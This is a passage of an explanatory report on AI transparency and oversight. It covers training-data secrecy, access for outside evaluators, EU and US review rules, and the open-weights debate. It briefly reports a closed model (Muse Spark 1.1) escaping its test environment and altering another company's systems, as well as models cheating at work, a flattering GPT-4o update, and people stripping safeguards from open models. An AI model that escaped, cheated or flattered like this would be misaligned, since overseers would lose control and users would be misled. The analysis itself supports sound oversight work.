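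Ahsan's team chose Olmo because they needed access to its internal activity, which any open-weight model would have provided. The cutoff study needed published data, but Olmo was only one of the eight models or model families it tested, and its most detailed search was of RedPajama's data. Mo's team repeated their patching on Qwen, whose data is secret. They did need Olmo's data to find that the model relied more on the whole name for drugs that occur more often, but the correlations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.19. Ai2's claim best fits Spiesberger's search for leaked questions.

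### LAION-5B and Books3

Two cases from 2023 had much larger consequences. The German non-profit LAION had published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, for training image generators. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight model.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's dataset included links to child abuse images. He identified them without looking at the pictures, by using the dataset's safety scores to select suspicious links and software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and child protection organisations and other outside checks confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links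 removed. But it could not recall copies already downloaded or remove the images' influence from models already trained.

Books3 contained the text of nearly 200,000 books, most of them under copyright, taken from a pirate website. It was part of the Pile, a public dataset that many early open models were trained on. The journalist Alex Reisner worked out which books it contained, and in September 2023 *The Atlantic* published an index of about 183,000 of them that anyone could search by author. Thousands of writers could then check whether their work was in it.

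A Danish anti-piracy group had already got the main public copy of Books3 taken offline that summer. Authors cited the dataset in lawsuits against several AI companies. In 2025, a judge ruled for Meta in one such case, largely because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle another, though the settlement covered books from two other pirate libraries.

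The weights could not have provided the same evidence in either case. A model may be able to generate an abusive image or reproduce a page of a novel, but it can't reliably list the data its developers used to train it.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Companies that sell closed models usually disclose little more about their training data than its cutoff date, size and main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

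*Dated Data*, by Cheng and colleagues, attributes secrecy about training data to competition. Collecting, filtering and mixing data is expensive, and a rival could copy the result for free. That is a good reason to keep the exact mixture secret, but a much weaker one for refusing to say whether a particular benchmark or book is in the data, since a rival would learn little from the answer.

Copyright gives companies two reasons to withhold training data. A company may be allowed to train on a text but not to republish it, so it can't post its whole dataset. It may also fear that disclosure will help people sue it. Meta named Books3 as a source for its first Llama model in February 2023, but that July it described the data for Llama 2 only in general terms. The fear of lawsuits is understandable, but it gives authors more reason to want disclosure. A search tool can avoid the republication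 problem. *The Atlantic*'s index let people look up a book without giving them its text, and Ai2 offers a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in a training dataset.

Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold some kinds of data. The summaries in Ahsan's study came from a database of 331,793 hospital notes on 145,915 patients. A hospital can remove the names from such notes and limit access to approved researchers, as happened here. That would be far harder with trillions of tokens from the web, where personal details can be anywhere. Publication can also do direct harm. LAION's list gave anyone who downloaded it working links to abuse images, but Thiel could not have found those images if LAION had kept the list private.

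Openness also exposes a developer to criticism that its secretive competitors avoid. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that if readers hold the leaked test questions against Olmo, developers will have another reason to keep their data private.

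## Who may inspect AI models, and the dispute over public release

Outsiders could find the leaked test questions in Olmo's training data because Ai2 had published the data. The developers of the most capable models publish neither data nor weights. To learn about those models, outsiders have to pay to use them, read what the developer writes about them, or get the developer's permission to look more closely.

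### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Ordinary paid access is enough for a good deal of testing. Testers can count how often a closed model cheats at everyday work, try to get past its safeguards, or check its published scores. But they are testing the product as sold. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits can leave a tester with too small a sample. Paid access also starts on the day of release, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

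When developers publish a new model, they describe their own tests in a safety report, often called a system card. Readers can check some statements in these reports but have to take others on trust. The same is true of METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, even though METR is an outside organisation.

| Statement | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
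| Newer models score higher on benchmarks | The scores, if the benchmark is public and the models are still on sale |
| Progress was about twice as fast as before | Only how widely METR's estimates varied with its method |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Very little, because of Anthropic's redactions |

When a developer reports that a model without its safeguards could not help anyone build a weapon, that claim is often the most important one for safety and the hardest to check. Customers can't buy that version of the model, so they can't repeat the test.

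Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle severe risks from future models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest (34%) and Cohere's lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The scores measure what the companies promise in writing, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising in a young industry.

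More usefully, they found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as whether to pause development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The law may even encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

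### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an index of how much AI companies disclose. Companies earn one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, on topics such as training data, computing power, tests and the effects of a model after release. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average score in the latest edition, from December 2025, as 40. The average in the previous edition, in 2024, was 58. IBM, which publishes the weights of its models, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

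The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much more secretive the companies became. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a revised set of indicators and a different group of companies. Participation also changed. In 2024, developers' reports for the index disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers compiled the other six themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those six included Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

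The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by describing a bad practice openly. It is also out of date as a guide to particular models. It scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer generations.

Publishing weights does not guarantee a high score for transparency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, with a maximum score of 42. The ten best-documented models all had open weights, led by the Swiss model Apertus 70B with 38, but the worst-documented model, with 18, also had open weights.

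### Evaluators whom the developer admits

Some developers invite outside organisations to check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. These evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Most evaluators can only send text to the model and read its replies, and sometimes its written reasoning.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that developers and governments can at least state clearly what an evaluator received.

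| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text in and text out | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | All internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

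More access helps evaluators find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only text would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. An evaluator who can read token probabilities and knows which reply to look for can calculate its probability directly. Access to a version that doesn't refuse requests also helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

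With more time and information, evaluators can also repeat a surprising test and discover that they had overestimated the danger.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a method for defeating the safeguards, or carry one company's secrets to another. Researchers have worked out a closed model's internal dimensions from the probabilities its programming interface returned. Charnock and colleagues believe developers can manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of everything an evaluator does. Evaluators could also examine a model's internal activity through a special interface without receiving the weights. The argument is reasonable but rests largely on analogies with other industries, and Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

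Even with better access, the developer would still decide whom to invite, which version they test, how long they have, and often what they may publish. An organisation that embarrasses a developer may not be invited again, so one that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. Nobody has measured how much this affects published results. METR's assessment shows that an invited evaluator can say openly that the company withheld evidence from readers, but readers get no results from evaluations that the developer never allowed.

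Governments could choose the evaluators instead. CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further and require audits twice a year by government-licensed organisations, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government tests could be faster and more independent than audits by a new private industry. Any such requirement would be limited by CAISI's staff and equipment.

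A government agency is independent of the developer but still subject to politics. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 the department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Outsiders cannot test a closed model while it is offline, even if the developer would have allowed it.

### Legal protection for testers

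Someone who tests a closed model without an invitation has to accept the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get past the safeguards. The company can close the tester's account, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to close the accounts of people who test in good faith or sue them.

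American law gives these testers little protection. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over accounts, which that law does not govern. The Great American AI Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An evaluator under contract might qualify, but a university researcher with an ordinary account would not.

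European protection is better but narrow. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not misusing people's private data. The promise covers evaluators whom the developer has admitted, but it does not clearly protect anyone who starts testing without asking.

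Publishing the weights removes most of this problem. People who have downloaded a model don't need an account that the developer could close. They only have to obey the licence and the law.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

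Developers who sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, which the Act itself does not require. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for evaluators and found none. Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code leaves vague. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to make it more specific. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance in some other way.

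A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models have to meet the same requirements as closed ones.

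It can be hard for outsiders to tell which rules apply. A common estimate of the computation used in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold if Moonshot AI trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. The company has not disclosed the size of the training data. The model's licence probably rules out the exemption anyway, since the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open-source if some commercial users need a separate agreement.

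*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code allows for the difficulty of monitoring an open-weight model after release, and directs developers to focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand. This is sensible, but it makes testing before release more important, because the developer won't have another chance to control the model.

### The US voluntary review

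President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a review of advanced models before release. According to Mondaq, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days, but the order doesn't require them to obtain a licence or permit. Refusing may still be risky, since the government can put pressure on a company in other ways. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency runs the benchmarks and that they are classified. The public therefore can't check them for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

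The detailed rules are secret too. The public knows about them only through people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that several of these people said the review covers only closed models, and that there was no clear definition of the abilities or security risks that would bring a model within it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who also described an exemption for open-weight models. The two outlets may have shared some sources, so their reports may not be fully independent.

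The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they matched the best closed models. The rules were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so readers could not check whether the change had happened. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

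Including open-weight models in a voluntary review would have little effect on Chinese ones unless their developers chose to take part. Once those models are released, the US government can test them without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it can't stop people from downloading them.

Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois one requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper. The governor had not yet signed it in June, but by late July *Congress moves at tech pace* listed it among the state laws that a federal bill would override. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

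### The argument that scrutiny justifies release

On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open weights. Its signatories include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Much of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. It also makes the safety argument that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine and improve open ones.

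Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. NVIDIA sells the chips that run the models, and companies such as Fireworks and Together AI sell access to them. That is a reason to check the argument, not to dismiss it. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Serious scrutiny needs access that closed models do not provide.
2. Publishing the weights gives many more people that access.
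3. What those people find changes what developers or governments do.

Some kinds of scrutiny require published weights. Without them, outsiders can't look inside a model, retrain it freely, or re-test a version that the company has withdrawn. But outsiders can often assess what a model does before its weights are public. Before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, Britain and the United States found that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network. Weights are often not enough to show where a behaviour came from, because the answer is in the training data.

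The second premise is harder to defend for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3. The models that individuals and university teams re-tested on their own hardware or rented chips usually had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Among larger models, a security company examined DeepSeek-R1, and a government agency ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. People with less money can test a large model through a hosting company, but that gives them little more access than a closed model's customers have.

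In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list a broader pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights. They also argue that misuse of the largest models is mostly a concern with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. The same requirements exclude most independent testers, so a developer that describes its model as too demanding for most criminals to use can't also count on many outsiders to inspect it.

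But the number of people who can inspect a model matters less than it may seem, because one competent team can publish its findings for everyone. Those people also include some whom no developer would have invited. The start-up behind Reflection 70B, for example, had no reason to ask for a test that would show its model doing worse than the one it was based on.

The evidence for the third premise comes from individual cases, not a measured rate. Moonshot AI corrected its formatting files after an outside engineer's tests of Kimi K2 failed, and Microsoft updated its software after a test showed that gpt-oss-120b scored low on Azure. Ai2 fixed the leak in Olmo's training data. The developers of K2-Think do not appear to have answered their critics directly.

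These cases show that outside findings can improve software, data and published claims, but none shows outsiders using public weights to discover a dangerous ability and a developer then making the public safer. In one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing a model's behaviour, OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o, a closed model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the repair works only where people choose to install it.

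There is even less evidence about governments. CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. A few days later, the White House reportedly left open-weight models out of its review. The White House then reportedly considered adding them, but there is no public evidence that the test results were the reason.

Public release allows more scrutiny of a model, which greatly helps research and the checking of a developer's claims. Scrutiny is a weaker argument for release on safety grounds, because most of it comes after the release, when the developer can no longer act on all the findings. The argument is also stronger for some models than for others. Researchers can learn a great deal about how language models work from one with 7 billion parameters, which poses far less danger than the most capable models.

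### The argument from misuse and irreversibility

The argument against release is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward, so releasing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake. Even the industry letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

A licence doesn't restore that control. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its models, though Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

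How much the asymmetry matters depends on what a delay would achieve. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model would enable serious harm, *d* is the chance that more testing would reveal this, *H* is the harm that the release would add, and *B* is the benefit lost while everyone waits. Ignoring other costs, the delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *B*

If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and tests would detect the danger half the time, testing before release is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than 200 times the benefit lost. The harm from a small translation model surely wouldn't be that large, but the harm from a model that might help someone start a pandemic could be.

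Both sides can find support in this calculation. If an equally capable model is already available to download, *H* is close to zero and waiting achieves little. If pre-release tests are poor, *d* is low, so a short delay helps little and the choice is between releasing the model and withholding it. The benefit lost includes protection, because defenders may use an open-weight model to find flaws before attackers do.

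The weakest part of the argument is the evidence for *p*. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, and they were right that we can infer little from it about more capable models. But it doesn't support a high estimate of the danger either. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a modified Chinese model how to make a virus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model's safeguards were gone, but readers can't conclude that the model increased the danger without knowing whether the answer was correct and would help somebody in a laboratory.

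### What the participants want

Few people in this dispute want to ban open weights altogether, and some of their positions are compatible.

| Position | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should avoid early restrictions | The signatories of the July letter | Restrictions that come after a dangerous release can't undo it |
| The more capable the model, the stricter the conditions for releasing it | Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel | Someone has to set the thresholds and test for them |
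| Open models need the same review as closed ones before release | MacCarthy | Foreign developers may ignore it |
| Weights alone are not open enough | James Landay of Stanford HAI | Some data can't lawfully or safely be published |

Opposition to restrictions continued through the autumn. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

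Under the tiered approach, developers would release a model openly only with credible evidence that they could manage its risks. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the weights of some models might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This restriction would be hard to maintain. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. Access through a controlled interface would be safer, but users would not have the weights themselves.

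Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and would have to follow such rules, accepts part of the case for them. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues propose that warning signs should trigger action earlier for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't add protection later. The framework is a proposal and does not show that Z.ai will hold back a model that fails.

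MacCarthy opposes bans on open models in general but wants the government to test them before release and ban those that fail. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of its test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he argues that it would be odd if this excused the company from testing whether the new model would do the same.

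He is less convincing on why a review would still help when people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training a copy on their answers. But a closed model's developer can watch for this and shut down the account. A better reply would be that reviewers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge it on the result.

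MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so most businesses would give up a banned model even if criminals kept copies. This should work best for the largest models, which few people can run without a data centre. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly sees a role for controls after publication only at certain chokepoints. A model small enough for a home computer has no such chokepoint. American law also doesn't reach foreign data centres, so MacCarthy wants an agreement with China.

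Landay agrees with the letter's warning against restrictions but thinks its goal is too modest. He told Stanford HAI that open weights let people answer "Can I run this?" but not whether anyone can trust the model or build on it. He wants universities to build leading models whose data and methods outsiders can examine. Outsiders could scrutinize such models better than models released as weights alone, but the risk of misuse would be no lower, since the weights would be just as public.

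### Whether supervised access could replace public weights

At the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, an invited evaluator could do most of what a person with downloaded weights can do, including fine-tuning the model and reading its internal activity. The developer could also supply computing power and details of the training data, which don't come with a download. Most importantly, the evaluator could test the model before release, when a bad result could still prevent the release. Supervised access is therefore the better way to test for dangerous abilities, provided that evaluators get enough time and can publish what they find.

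Access limited to approved evaluators would be a poor replacement for much of the work that outsiders do. Researchers would have to explain in advance what they were looking for, and many of the most useful findings began when someone tried something no committee had requested. Even with 20 approved evaluators, a developer would be unlikely to have one who knew how the model handled a minor language or an unusual legal system. Once the access ended, nobody could repeat the work, and any later dispute about what the model had done would depend on the developer's records.

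Supervised access would also have been harder to design without public weights. Charnock and colleagues drew some of their more advanced methods from research on open-weight models, which anyone could experiment on without needing permission.

A developer that intends to publish its weights can use both methods by giving independent evaluators access first, then releasing the model if they find no serious danger. This delays release by some weeks. Models that fail are harder to handle, because outsiders would then have only the evaluators' account of why the model was withheld. It would therefore matter a great deal who chose the evaluators and what they were free to publish.
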